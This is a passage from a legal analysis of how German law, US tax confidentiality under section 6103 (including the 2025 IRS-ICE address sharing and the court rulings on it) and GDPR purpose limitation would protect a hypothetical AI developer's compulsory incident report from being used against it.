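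The clauses protect a company's staff less well. Germany imposes administrative fines on companies rather than prosecuting them, so section 42(4), read literally, protects only notifiers who are individuals, such as a doctor with their own practice. When a company files a notice, the company is the notifier, and the notice could be used to prosecute a security manager who wrote it. Some commentators would extend the clause to managers who act for the company, since otherwise it would rarely apply.

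German lawyers also dispute whether EU law allows section 43(4) to protect companies. Critics point out that Article 83 of the GDPR requires regulators, when they set a fine, to consider whether the organisation notified them of the infringement. They argue that this makes sense only if a notice can lead to a fine. They add that nothing obliged Germany to give companies this much protection. *Orkem* gives companies only a right not to admit an infringement, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1997 that companies cannot rely on the German constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, because it derives from human dignity. If the critics are right, German regulators and courts must ignore section 43(4) whenever it conflicts with the GDPR.

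Defenders rely on Article 83(8), which requires "appropriate procedural safeguards" for fines under both EU and national law. They say a limit on evidence is such a safeguard. The regulator can still fine the company if it proves the case with other evidence.

The Court of Justice gave the critics some support in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023). German law made it hard to fine a company without first attributing the infringement to a particular person. The court held that the GDPR alone sets the substantive conditions for a fine and leaves member states only the procedure. Section 43(4) was not at issue. Although it looks procedural, it could prevent a fine altogether if it bans regulators from following up a notice, because they often learn of a breach only that way. The clause is therefore most vulnerable in its broadest reading and when it protects a company. *DB v Consob* gives Germany a good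 reason to keep it for individual notifiers.

The dispute has produced more commentary than case law. The first German fine under the GDPR shows why the dispute matters. In September 2018 the chat platform Knuddels notified the data-protection regulator of the state of Baden-Württemberg that hackers had stolen and published the details of about 330,000 users. In November the regulator fined it €20,000 for storing passwords unencrypted. The regulator's announcement said it had learned of the unencrypted storage from the company's disclosures and praised the company for its candour, but did not mention section 43(4) or whether Knuddels had consented. The regulator could have defended the fine by pointing to the passwords the hackers had published. A company whose stolen data had not been published would have had a stronger objection to the use of its disclosures.

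If Tarn and Colby were both German, the clause would probably protect Colby but not Tarn. Colby was responsible for its staff's passwords, so it would have to file the Article 33 notice, and the regulator could not use the notice to fine Colby for poor security. Prosecutors could use the notice against Tarn's staff, because those staff did not file it. Tarn's incident report falls under the AI Act, which the German clauses do not cover. Extending them to AI reports would bind German prosecutors and regulators but not the Commission, so only the EU legislature could protect Tarn's report from the Commission's AI Office.

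## Tax confidentiality and its erosion

American tax law protects compulsory reports mostly by limiting who may read them, whereas Germany's clauses limit what an authority may do with them. The American protection covers companies as well as people. Income from crime is taxable, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, needs honest answers from people with good reason to lie. The instructions for its income tax form give drug dealing as an example of such income. Under *Sullivan* and *Garner*, a taxpayer who fears prosecution must still file and may object only to particular questions, and an objection alerts the IRS that there may be something to find.

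Congress also encourages taxpayers to answer by keeping their returns confidential. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code forbids the IRS to disclose a return, even to other parts of the government, unless the code makes an exception. The code now has many exceptions, and in 2025 the IRS relied on one of them to give immigration officers the addresses of about 47,000 people.

### When neighbours could read a tax bill

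Congress has also tried making tax information public. In the 1860s anyone could inspect the lists of people who paid income tax, and newspapers printed them. The Revenue Act of 1924 again made each taxpayer's name, address and tax payment public. Its supporters hoped that publicity would expose rich people who paid too little. In October 1924 newspapers filled pages with the payments of the wealthy. The Justice Department prosecuted publishers, arguing that people could look at the lists but not print them, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1925. Congress ended the policy the following year.

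After the repeal, neighbours could no longer see the returns, but the government could. The returns were still legally public records, and the executive branch decided who could see them, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). Under that law, a president could order the IRS to make a person's tax information public "for any reason or no reason at all", Judge Karen Henderson wrote in a 2018 opinion reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

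President Richard Nixon's staff tried to use the tax agency against his opponents. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people who worked for or gave money to Nixon's election rival, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Two officials, rather than any rule, protected the people on it. In 1974 the second article of impeachment against Nixon accused him of trying to obtain confidential tax information for unlawful purposes.

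The Tax Reform Act of 1976 moved control over access to tax information from the president to Congress. Senator Lowell Weicker, a Republican, called the Act a remedy for "the chain of abuses we call Watergate", according to *FOIA Cases*, a web page by the privacy group EPIC. The Senate Finance Committee reasoned that people should have about as much privacy in their tax information as in the papers they keep at home. The IRS later told its staff that federal investigators should not be able to get information more easily from the IRS than from the taxpayer.

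### How section 6103 works

The first subsection of the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* forbids federal employees, and state employees who receive tax data, to disclose returns or return information except as the tax code authorises. "Return information" covers nearly everything the IRS collects or writes down about a person's tax affairs, including what banks and employers report.

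The widest exception is for tax enforcement. IRS staff may see whatever their work requires, and Justice Department lawyers may use returns in civil and criminal tax cases without asking a judge. Section 6103 therefore does not protect taxpayers from the authority that collects their returns. In 1930 Al Capone's lawyer, hoping for a settlement, sent the tax authorities a letter estimating Capone's income, and prosecutors used it to help convict him of tax evasion, as they still could today.

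For other federal crimes, the rules depend on where the information came from. A prosecutor who wants a return, or anything else the taxpayer supplied, needs an order from a federal judge. A senior Justice Department official must authorise the application. The judge, who hears only the government's side, must find three things:

1. There is reasonable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime.
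2. There is reasonable cause to believe that the return is or may be relevant to that crime.
3. The government wants the return only for a federal criminal investigation or proceeding about that crime, and cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere.

If *Garner* arose today, prosecutors would need such an order before they could show the jury the gambler's returns.

Criminal investigators can get tax information from the IRS without a court order if it came from someone other than the taxpayer. Suppose a bank tells the IRS that it paid a customer $9,000 in interest. The FBI can get the bank's figure through a written request, but it needs a court order to see the interest the customer reported. Judge Harry Edwards set out the conditions for a written request in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), a D.C. Circuit decision. The head of an agency, its inspector general or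 one of certain Justice Department officials must sign it. It must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal statute under investigation and the reasons why the information may be relevant. The IRS may then send the information only to staff who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case, and they may use it only for that case.

Tax confidentiality also has exceptions for benefit agencies. The Social Security Administration needs earnings records to calculate pensions, state agencies use tax data to trace parents who owe child support, and welfare offices verify the income applicants report. Most of the people affected have asked the government for money, so an income check would surprise them less than a criminal investigation would.

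The U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information* makes it a felony for current and former federal employees and contractors to wilfully disclose tax information without authority, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. Federal employees who are convicted also lose their jobs. Since 1997, looking at a return without authority has been a lesser crime. A taxpayer can sue the government for $1,000 per unlawful disclosure or for the actual loss, whichever is greater, and for punitive damages if the disclosure was wilful or grossly negligent. The government is not liable if the official misread section 6103 in good faith.

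The criminal penalty is a real threat to someone who acts alone. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, leaked the tax records of President Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to journalists, and in January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

These penalties punish the official but do little for a defendant whose return reached a prosecutor unlawfully. Section 6103 makes tax information confidential but contains no general bar on using it once disclosed. Congress provided that if a trial court wrongly admits tax information under the section's rules for criminal cases, that error is not, by itself, a reason to reverse the judgment. Appeals courts have also generally refused to exclude evidence obtained through an unlawful disclosure, because Congress chose other remedies.

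### Tarn's report as a tax return

If Congress copied section 6103 into an AI reporting law, replacing the IRS with the receiving agency and the tax code with the AI law, Tarn's incident report would have the status of a tax return.

| Who wants the information | What they would need |
|---|---|
| The receiving agency, to fine Tarn under the AI law | Nothing |
| A federal prosecutor with a computer-crime case, who wants Tarn's report | A judge's order |
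| The same prosecutor, who wants what Colby told the agency | A written request |
| A state attorney general, suing under consumer-protection law | No route through the agency |
| Colby, suing for negligence | No route through the agency, but it can ask the court for Tarn's own copy |

Tarn would be better off than under the California, New York or Illinois law, mainly because of the fourth row. A rule like section 6103 would keep incident reports out of a case like California's suit against OpenAI unless the state obtained them another way. The engineer's email would be less protected. If the engineer had sent the agency a copy without Tarn's knowledge, a prosecutor could get it by written request, because that copy did not come from Tarn. An investigator who already knew about the email could also subpoena it from Tarn, regardless of the agency's duty of confidentiality.

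The first row shows the main weakness. A company that breaks its own safety framework would still be giving the evidence to the office that can fine it. This is tolerable in tax law because the IRS has many other ways to detect hidden income, such as reports from banks and employers. An AI agency has few, so it depends much more on companies' willingness to report incidents.

### The exceptions Congress added

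Congress began to change the 1976 rules in 1978, when it added a sentence to the rule on written requests. Under that sentence, a taxpayer's identity, including the mailing address, does not count as information from the taxpayer. A Senate report explained that there had been confusion over whether the IRS could attach a name and address to the other information it sent, so the recipient would know whom the information concerned. This clarifying amendment became the legal basis for the address sharing of 2025.

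In 1982 Congress made it easier for prosecutors to get court orders for tax returns. They had previously had to show that a return was likely to be evidence of the crime, but now it only has to be potentially relevant. In 1984 Congress let welfare, food-stamp and Medicaid offices check applicants' incomes against tax data. By 1998 Congress was worried enough about the accumulating exceptions to commission a study. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *JCT Reports on Confidentiality and Disclosure Provisions* (2000) contains its staff's proposals to "improve and rationalize" the rules. Congress later opened some of the data to the health-insurance marketplaces (2010) and expanded access for federal student aid (2019).

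Congress made the largest change to the rules for investigators after the attacks of September 2001. A law signed in January 2002 allowed the IRS, on request or on its own initiative, to give federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies information about terrorism that came from anyone except the taxpayer. A judge must still approve access to the returns themselves, but the government can now show that a return may be relevant to a terrorist incident, threat or activity instead of pointing to a specific crime. Congress first made these powers temporary, renewed them several times and made them permanent in 2008.

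Each of these exceptions has a defensible purpose, and anyone can read the statute to see who receives which information. But a person who files today discloses their income to many more offices than a person who filed in 1977. The exceptions also cover returns filed before Congress enacted them, so a taxpayer filing a return cannot know who will be able to read it ten years later.

### Three requests for addresses

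People who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number file with an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS introduced in 1996. Many of them are in the United States illegally, and the IRS had long told them that it did not share their data with immigration authorities. In 2017 it told the *Washington Post* that it was not authorised to share tax data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. In 2025 the IRS staff manual still described requests for addresses alone as invalid.

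In February 2025, ICE first asked the IRS for addresses, Social Security numbers, information on relatives and internet data for about 700,000 people with standing deportation orders. IRS officials refused because the request did not meet the legal conditions.

On 7 April the two agencies signed an agreement that, on paper, followed the statute closely. ICE would identify each person, give an address and the relevant tax years, name the officers working on the case, and cite a criminal law, normally the one against wilfully staying more than 90 days after a final removal order. ICE had to cite a crime because section 6103 does not allow tax returns to be disclosed for ordinary deportation cases, which are civil.

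In June ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official told the IRS the "primary goal" was to add the latest addresses to ICE's data. The IRS refused again because the head of ICE had not signed the request, and ICE had not given specific reasons, properly identified the officers, or promised to use the data only for criminal cases.

Within a week ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS official who had handled the June refusal told colleagues to send nothing without his approval. Treasury officials then told IRS staff to seek approval from a different official, who gave it the same day. On 7 August the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses, or 3.7 per cent of the number requested. ICE had named one employee as personally and directly engaged in all the cases.

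The IRS had matched 90.3 per cent of these people by name and taxpayer number without checking the address that ICE was supposed to provide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). Its software checked only whether the address field contained a number of five or nine digits, the length of a US postcode. On 11 February 2026 the government admitted to the courts that some entries had read "Unknown Address" or lacked a street name. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the 47,289 cases, or at most about 2,400 people, had this defect. The IRS has called the defect an error, but it was a predictable result of approving most disclosures without comparing addresses.

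### The government's argument

The government's strongest argument is the text of the statute. The IRS must answer a valid written request for return information that did not come from the taxpayer, and Congress put addresses in that category in 1978. ICE may therefore request an address without a judge's order. In *Centro*, immigrant organisations challenged the April agreement, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them on 24 February 2026, with Edwards calling the relevant text "crystal clear".

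The organisations replied that a request must already contain the person's address, so Congress can't have meant to let agencies request only that. Edwards answered that an agency may hold an old address and want the current one. The organisations also cited a 1982 conference report, in which members of Congress wrote that identity information should remain protected unless an agency was asking for something more. The government cited a 1981 Senate committee report on finding men who had failed to register for the military draft, which supported the opposite reading. Edwards considered this history murky and in any case would not let it override the words of the statute. He gave no weight to the IRS's earlier view, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

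The organisations' best point was that section 6103 has a separate exception for locating fugitives from justice, which requires a court order. It seems odd for Congress to require a judge's approval to find a fugitive but not to find over a million people whom no court has charged. Edwards answered that the fugitive exception opens the whole return, including what the taxpayer supplied, whereas a written request does not. That is a fair reading of the text, but it also means that investigators who want only an address now have little reason to use the stricter route.

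The ruling was narrow because the organisations had sued before the IRS sent any data. The court considered only the agreement itself, which it regarded as a non-binding policy statement that courts could not review. Edwards stressed that section 6103 does not allow "freewheeling disclosure". He noted that government lawyers had just admitted that the IRS had not followed the address rule as they had described it, and wrote that the court expected the IRS to follow it that way in future.

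### The rulings on what the IRS did

The second lawsuit, *Center for Taxpayer Rights*, concerned the actual transfer. On 21 November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked further sharing except in strict compliance with the statute. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law by abandoning its old policy without explaining why or considering the people who had relied on it, and by sending data to an employee who could not have been personally engaged in more than a million investigations. The government had argued that an investigation can start with "a high-level view of agency data", but she read the statute narrowly and held that passing data on does not count as being personally engaged in an investigation.

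The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld her order on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the IRS had merely checked for "any random five or nine digits" (quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*). The court agreed that the recipient had to be someone working on the case. It distinguished its February ruling, reasoning that the IRS's procedure had departed from the agreement and was itself a final decision that courts could review. The two rulings are compatible, and Judge Patricia Millett joined both.

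The government had objected that the injunction hindered criminal investigations. "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court," Pillard replied, as Raymond (2026) reported in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it disagreed and would keep using every lawful tool to find people with final removal orders. The order also requires the IRS to notify the trial court before disclosing anything to ICE. The IRS can do this under seal, so suspects don't have to learn of it, according to All Rise News.

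The third lawsuit, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026), covered the data that ICE already had. On 5 February, six months after the transfer, Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts ordered ICE and its parent department not to view, copy, use or rely on it. Hers is the only ruling of the three that works like a use bar, because it binds the agency that received the information. On 27 January the same court had declined to bind the IRS, since Kollar-Kotelly's order already did. The government appealed, arguing that the injunction was hampering criminal enforcement (Sikes 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*). It also argued that the organisations had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled them to sue (Shaw, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, on the reply brief).

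The First Circuit, the appeals court for Massachusetts, heard the appeal on 7 October 2026. Its judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court had not ruled by early December, and both injunctions remained in force.

Neither injunction forbids ICE to ask the IRS for addresses. Under the *Centro* ruling, the IRS would have to reply if ICE named the officers actually working on each case, supplied a real address for each person and kept the answers out of civil deportation work. Much of the remaining protection comes from the enormous effort this would take for 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could amend the clause if it wants a different result.

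### Filing and revenue since the transfer

Most of the direct evidence about filing comes from one of the plaintiffs, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which runs a clinic that gives people on low incomes free or very cheap help. The clinic represented immigrants with individual taxpayer numbers in 14 cases in 2024, and in one case in 2025 by the time the Center asked for the injunction. By then the Center had held a tenth as many events as in the previous year and was spending nearly 10 per cent of the clinic's operating budget on extra outreach. Its director, Nina Olson, a former internal advocate for taxpayers at the IRS, gave these figures in a sworn declaration.

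Kollar-Kotelly accepted this as proof of harm to the clinic, but it is weak evidence of what happened nationally. The numbers are small, they come from an organisation that had to show harm before it could sue, and the 2025 figures do not cover a full year. Immigration raids were also keeping people away from many public services, regardless of what the IRS did with its data.

In April 2025, before any data was shared, Yale University's Budget Lab estimated that the agreement could cost the federal government about $313 billion over ten years, with a range from $147 billion to $479 billion. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how many people would stop reporting income or move to cash work, which was largely unknown. FedScoop reported that Talwani's ruling put the taxes that noncitizens pay at "tens of billions of dollars", so the amount at stake is large even if few people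 drop out of the tax system.

National filing totals are a poor measure of whether immigrants have stopped filing. Returns with individual taxpayer numbers make up only a few million of more than 160 million, so a sharp fall among immigrants would barely show. Revenue would fall more slowly than the number of returns, because employers withhold tax from wages whether or not a worker files. Counting only the returns with individual taxpayer numbers would help, but a fall in those could also reflect a change Congress made to the child tax credit. From the 2025 tax year, a family can claim the credit only if at least one parent has a Social Security number, so many immigrant families lost a good reason to file just as tax confidentiality weakened.

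In 1982 the Treasury's general counsel, Peter Wallison, warned the Treasury secretary about a plan to give taxpayers' addresses to the draft-registration agency. He wrote that the publicity would "inevitably have some effect" on people's willingness to give the IRS information. Nobody has yet measured that effect well enough to say how large it is.

### Which protections held

The requirement for a court order was effective. The IRS refused ICE's first request, which covered much more than addresses, and the courts found no sign that ICE received what people had reported about their income, for which it would have needed a judge's approval. The address clause relied instead on the IRS to check each request. IRS lawyers twice checked and refused, but the protection for addresses failed when Treasury officials sent the third request to someone else, which section 6103 does not prevent. Walters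 and Shultz had protected Nixon's opponents in 1972 in much the same way as the IRS lawyers, and Congress wrote the 1976 Act so that taxpayers would not have to depend on individual officials to protect them.

The criminal penalties gave IRS staff a personal reason to refuse, and Pillard reminded the government that its employees face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure. But an official who acts on a superior's legal approval can argue that the disclosure was not wilful, and the Justice Department, which defended the sharing in court, decides whether to prosecute. At $1,000 per person, civil damages for the August transfer could in theory reach $47 million if every disclosure was unlawful and the government could not show good faith. Few of those people are likely to sue an administration that is trying to deport them, and many may not know that the IRS disclosed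 their addresses. The IRS must tell a taxpayer about an unlawful disclosure only once an employee faces criminal charges or disciplinary action over it.

Organisations filled part of that gap, because all three courts let them sue on behalf of their members or over harm to their own work. Without those lawsuits the sharing would probably have continued. But Kollar-Kotelly's order came three and a half months after the transfer, and no court could undo ICE's use of an address before then. Someone whom ICE arrested at that address would have little chance of excluding the evidence, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the rule against unlawfully obtained evidence generally does not apply in deportation hearings.

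Tarn could sue more easily than the immigrants, since it would be the one injured by the misuse of its report and it has lawyers. But it would first have to know about the misuse, and California's section 22757.13 does not require the Office of Emergency Services to tell a developer when it forwards an incident report to another agency. Tarn might not learn that the attorney general had its report until it received the complaint.

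## Purpose limitation under the GDPR

Under the European Union's rule of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use them for another that is incompatible with it. American tax law protects a return by listing the offices that may see it, while the EU rule applies to almost any file about a person that a company or public authority keeps. If Tarn reported its incident in Europe, every authority that received the report would have to follow some version of this rule. But the rule protects the people in the report rather than the company, and a legislature can override it.

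### What counts as a new purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Personal data are any information about a human being who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Processing covers nearly anything done with the data, including storing, reading and sharing them.

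The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) explained the rule in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). An organisation must decide its purpose by the time it collects the data, and must state that purpose clearly. Anything it later does with the data counts as further processing, even copying them into a second database. Whether further processing is compatible with the original purpose matters only if it serves a different one.

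Because of that condition, the rule does not cover the use of the report that Tarn has most reason to expect. A national authority that receives incident reports to enforce the AI Act is serving the same purpose when it uses one to fine Tarn under that Act. The rule can help only when someone, such as a prosecutor with a computer-crime case, wants to use the report under a different law. The same is true of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and so comes under a separate 2018 regulation that imposes nearly identical rules on EU institutions.

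### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) gives an organisation five factors to consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a law that authorises it. Suppose a national AI authority has Tarn's report and wants to send the head of security's name to the office that grants security clearances for government work.

The authority must consider how closely the two purposes are linked. Preventing AI accidents and vetting a person's reliability overlap a little, but officials could do either without the other. The authority must also consider the context in which it got the data, especially its relationship with the person. The head of security wrote the report because the law required one, and would not expect it to affect a clearance. Data about health, religion or criminal offences calls for particular care, and an ignored warning might be evidence of an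 offence. The authority must weigh the possible consequences, which here include the end of a career. It must also consider safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, but neither would help here because the clearance office needs the name.

So the authority should not send it. Other cases will be harder to decide, because Article 6(4) assigns no weights to the factors and allows an organisation to consider others. The CJEU looks for "a specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and asks what people could legitimately expect. The obvious weakness of the test is that the authority that wants to share the data is the one applying it. But it must normally tell the person about the new purpose, so that they can object.

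After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's largest internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the database and notified the data-protection regulator two days after learning of the breach. The regulator fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for keeping the copy for nearly 18 months with no purpose.

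The judges thought the copying was probably compatible with the original purpose, because testing and repairing the customer database helps a company serve its subscribers, who would expect it to do so. But a separate rule forbids organisations to keep identifiable data longer than they need them, and the judges held that Digi's oversight did not excuse this.

For an AI developer, how the case began matters more than the ruling. Digi was legally required to notify the regulator, and its notice led to an inspection and then a formal investigation, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The judgment records no objection from Digi to the regulator's use of the notice. Purpose limitation would not have supported one, because the regulator used the notice for the purpose for which it collects breach notices. Germany's bar on using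 such notices is a separate national rule.

### How a law overrides the rule

Under Article 6(4), the compatibility test is unnecessary when a person consents to the new use or an EU or national law authorises it. The law must be "a necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" to protect one of the objectives in Article 23(1). The ten objectives include national security, the investigation and prosecution of crime, taxation, regulatory inspections connected with these, the protection of judicial proceedings and the enforcement of civil claims.

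Funta and Kohlenz (2026) write that the GDPR allows changes of purpose under "narrowly defined conditions". That describes the five factors fairly but overstates how narrow this exception is, since almost any kind of enforcement fits one of the ten objectives. A legislature that wanted prosecutors to read AI incident reports would need to write a law that judges regard as necessary and proportionate, but it would not have to show that prosecution is compatible with preventing accidents.

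In *SS SIA* (2022), the CJEU considered how detailed such a law must be. SS SIA ran a Latvian website where people advertised cars. On 28 August 2018 the tax authority asked it to provide, by 3 September, information on every passenger-car advert since 14 July, according to the Danish law firm Horten's *EU judgment tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. It also wanted direct access to the data or a new batch each month, with no end date. The authority hoped to find sellers who were not paying tax, but suspected nobody in particular.

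The judges applied the GDPR in full because a tax authority that collects data in this way is not investigating a crime, even if the data might later help a prosecutor. The authority could depart from the principles in Article 5 only if a law that satisfied Article 23 allowed it. The judges did not forbid bulk requests, but each request must be necessary for its specific purpose and must not cover a longer period than that purpose strictly requires (Wahl, 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*).

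The Latvian statute only required advertising websites to give the tax authority, on request, any information they had about taxpayers who advertised there. Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, regret that the court never clearly ruled on whether such a general law was enough. They conclude that it may be if the authority also gives detailed reasons for each request. They criticise the court for relying on Article 23 without explaining why it ignored Article 6(4). Legal scholars still disagree about whether Article 6(4) itself empowers countries to change the purpose or only refers to powers they have under other provisions.

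On that reading, a European version of New York's clause letting its office send reports to "other governmental entities" might be lawful. The agency would have to justify each transfer, and a transfer based on a short clause and a poorly reasoned letter would be open to challenge.

The company that holds the data also has duties. The Belgian law firm Eubelius warns in *Information requested by the tax authorities?* (2022) that a business that hands over personal data without checking the request may itself break the GDPR. Mikiver and Siitam mention a Latvian internet provider that had to pay €1.2 million in 2022 for giving customers' data to a debt collector. Tarn would therefore have a good reason to leave the engineer's name out of its report unless the reporting law required it.

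### A staff register in a building dispute

The same exception applies to private lawsuits. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023), a builder known as Fastec sued its client, Nycander, for the unpaid balance on an office building. Nycander replied that the workers had put in fewer hours than Fastec billed for. Swedish law requires an electronic register of everyone who works on a building site, with their identity numbers and start and finish times, so that tax inspectors can detect undeclared work. Nycander asked the court for 16 months of the register.

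Fastec objected that it kept the register for tax inspections and that giving it to a court would violate purpose limitation. The objection was about the workers' privacy, but their employer stood to gain from it.

The CJEU agreed with Fastec that a lawsuit was a new purpose. But a law imposing a general duty to produce evidence can override the rule, because it protects judicial proceedings and civil claims. A judge must still take account of the workers' interests and consider whether hearing a few witnesses would be enough. If the register is necessary, the judge may hide names or other details, limit public access to the file, or order the parties not to use the data outside the case.

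In *Case no. Ö 1750-20* (2023), the Swedish Supreme Court ended the dispute over the register by ordering the company that kept it to hand it over with the identity numbers blacked out. The court thought the workers had little at stake in an argument about a building contract, and that their names and hours were not very sensitive. Nycander had not explained why it needed the identity numbers.

Colby could use this judgment to get Tarn to hand over its report in a European negligence case. Tarn could object on behalf of its staff, as Fastec did, but would probably also have to disclose all the damaging facts about the company, with only some personal details removed. An order against using the data outside the case would be a narrow use bar. It would protect the engineer by stopping Colby's lawyers from sending the email to a newspaper, but it would not protect Tarn in the lawsuit.

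### When the data reach the police

When police and prosecutors investigate or prosecute crimes, Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR, through each country's implementing legislation. The directive has its own purpose-limitation rule, but Article 4(2) makes it easy to satisfy. An authority may use data for a different law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate. The authority does not have to weigh the GDPR's five compatibility factors.

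If an AI authority sent Tarn's report to a prosecutor, the GDPR would still apply to the transfer, so the authority would need a law that allowed it or a compatible purpose. The transfer is the best point at which to object, because once the prosecutor has the report, the prosecutor's need for it matters far more under the directive than Tarn's reason for writing it. The AI Act's confidentiality article would not block the transfer if national criminal law required the authority to provide the information.

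The limits of the directive became clear in *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022). In 2013 prosecutors in the Bulgarian town of Petrich opened an investigation into an incident in a bar, treating a man known as VS as a victim. Five years later they charged everyone involved, including VS. He complained that they were prosecuting him with data they had collected about him as a victim.

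The CJEU held that investigating a crime and prosecuting a person for it are different purposes, so prosecutors had to meet the conditions in Article 4(2). This favoured VS, but the CJEU also held that his earlier status as a victim had no bearing on whether the purpose had changed. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the use was necessary, adding that prosecutors must be able to rely on what an investigation finds. Tarn's engineer would begin as a helpful witness, but should expect no more protection than VS if investigators later suspected the engineer too.

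VS had also sued the state for damages because the case had taken so long. To defend the claim, the prosecutors gave the court the files they had compiled about him in 2016, after unrelated complaints that never led to charges. They wanted to show that police checks over those complaints, rather than the delay, had caused his health problems. The judges held that the GDPR applied again because defending a lawsuit is not part of prosecuting crime. They accepted that the defence could be a task in the public interest, provided that the prosecutors disclosed no more than necessary and VS had a chance to respond. The GDPR therefore gave VS a way to object but did not in itself bar the prosecutors from using the files.

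### Phone records in a misconduct inquiry

In one field the CJEU has gone much further. A Lithuanian public prosecutor was dismissed because his superiors concluded that he had unlawfully given information to a suspect and the suspect's lawyer. They relied partly on phone data showing who had contacted whom. Phone companies had kept the data under a law for fighting serious crime, and investigators had obtained them for that purpose.

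In September 2023 the court ruled that authorities could not reuse the data in a misconduct inquiry. Its press release, *The Directive on privacy and electronic communications precludes the use* (2023), ranks the public interests behind the ruling, with national security first, then serious crime and serious threats to public security, then crime in general. Corruption-related misconduct in office ranks below serious crime, so it could not justify reusing data that the state had obtained to fight serious crime.

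This works like a use bar, but the judges based it on the law on electronic communications and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, not on the GDPR (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-162/22 / Judgment*, 2023, reproducing the ruling in part). Wahl (2023) points out in *ECJ* that the ruling leaves several questions open, including what counts as serious crime and how the ranking applies elsewhere.

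A lawyer for Tarn's head of security could try to extend the reasoning by arguing that the state demanded the report to prevent disasters, so it should not use the report to punish a minor breach of workplace rules. A court would probably reject this argument. The judges were strict about phone records because they reveal the movements and contacts of people who are not suspected of anything, whereas an incident report concerns one event and a few employees.

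### Toll data, guest lists and fingerprints

Three databases show how purpose limits work when police badly want the data. The first belongs to Germany's motorway toll system, which has charged trucks by distance since 2005, using cameras and in-cab devices that record routes. In 2003, before the system started, a local court let investigators ask for toll data about a stolen truck. The legislature responded with a clause that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law. The ban applies no matter whom the data concern, so it protects haulage companies as well as drivers.

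From 2008 to 2013 a truck driver fired more than 700 shots at other vehicles on German motorways and seriously wounded a woman. The toll system had probably recorded his truck many times, but the clause barred the federal criminal police from consulting its data. They set up their own number-plate readers along the roads, compared the results with phone records and arrested him in June 2013. The police solved the case with an independent source, but it took them years and they had to record the plates of a great many innocent drivers.

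A purpose limitation clause depends on officials obeying it. During the pandemic, many German restaurants used Luca, an app that recorded who had visited and when, so that health offices could trace infections. The law had forbidden using guest lists for any other purpose since November 2020. Luca also encrypted its data so that neither the venue nor the health office could read it alone.

In November 2021 a man fell after leaving a bar in Mainz and later died. Police looking for witnesses turned to the local health office. According to the makers of Luca, a contact-tracing app, the office simulated an infection in the system, and the bar then released its guest list. The police contacted 21 guests. In January 2022 the prosecutors conceded that they had had no legal basis for this and apologised. Several states soon announced that they would not renew their contracts for the app, although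 contact tracing was also becoming less useful. Luca's encryption protected the data only if the venue or the health office refused improper requests.

The EU lawfully expanded the use of its Eurodac database beyond the original purpose. It opened the database in 2003 to compare asylum seekers' fingerprints, so that governments could tell whether someone had already applied in another country. In 2013 the EU legislature gave police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, access from July 2015 to fight terrorism and other serious crimes. Police first had to search their own fingerprint records, and a separate office had to approve each request. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU institutions on privacy, had objected that the existence of the data did not justify using them for another purpose.

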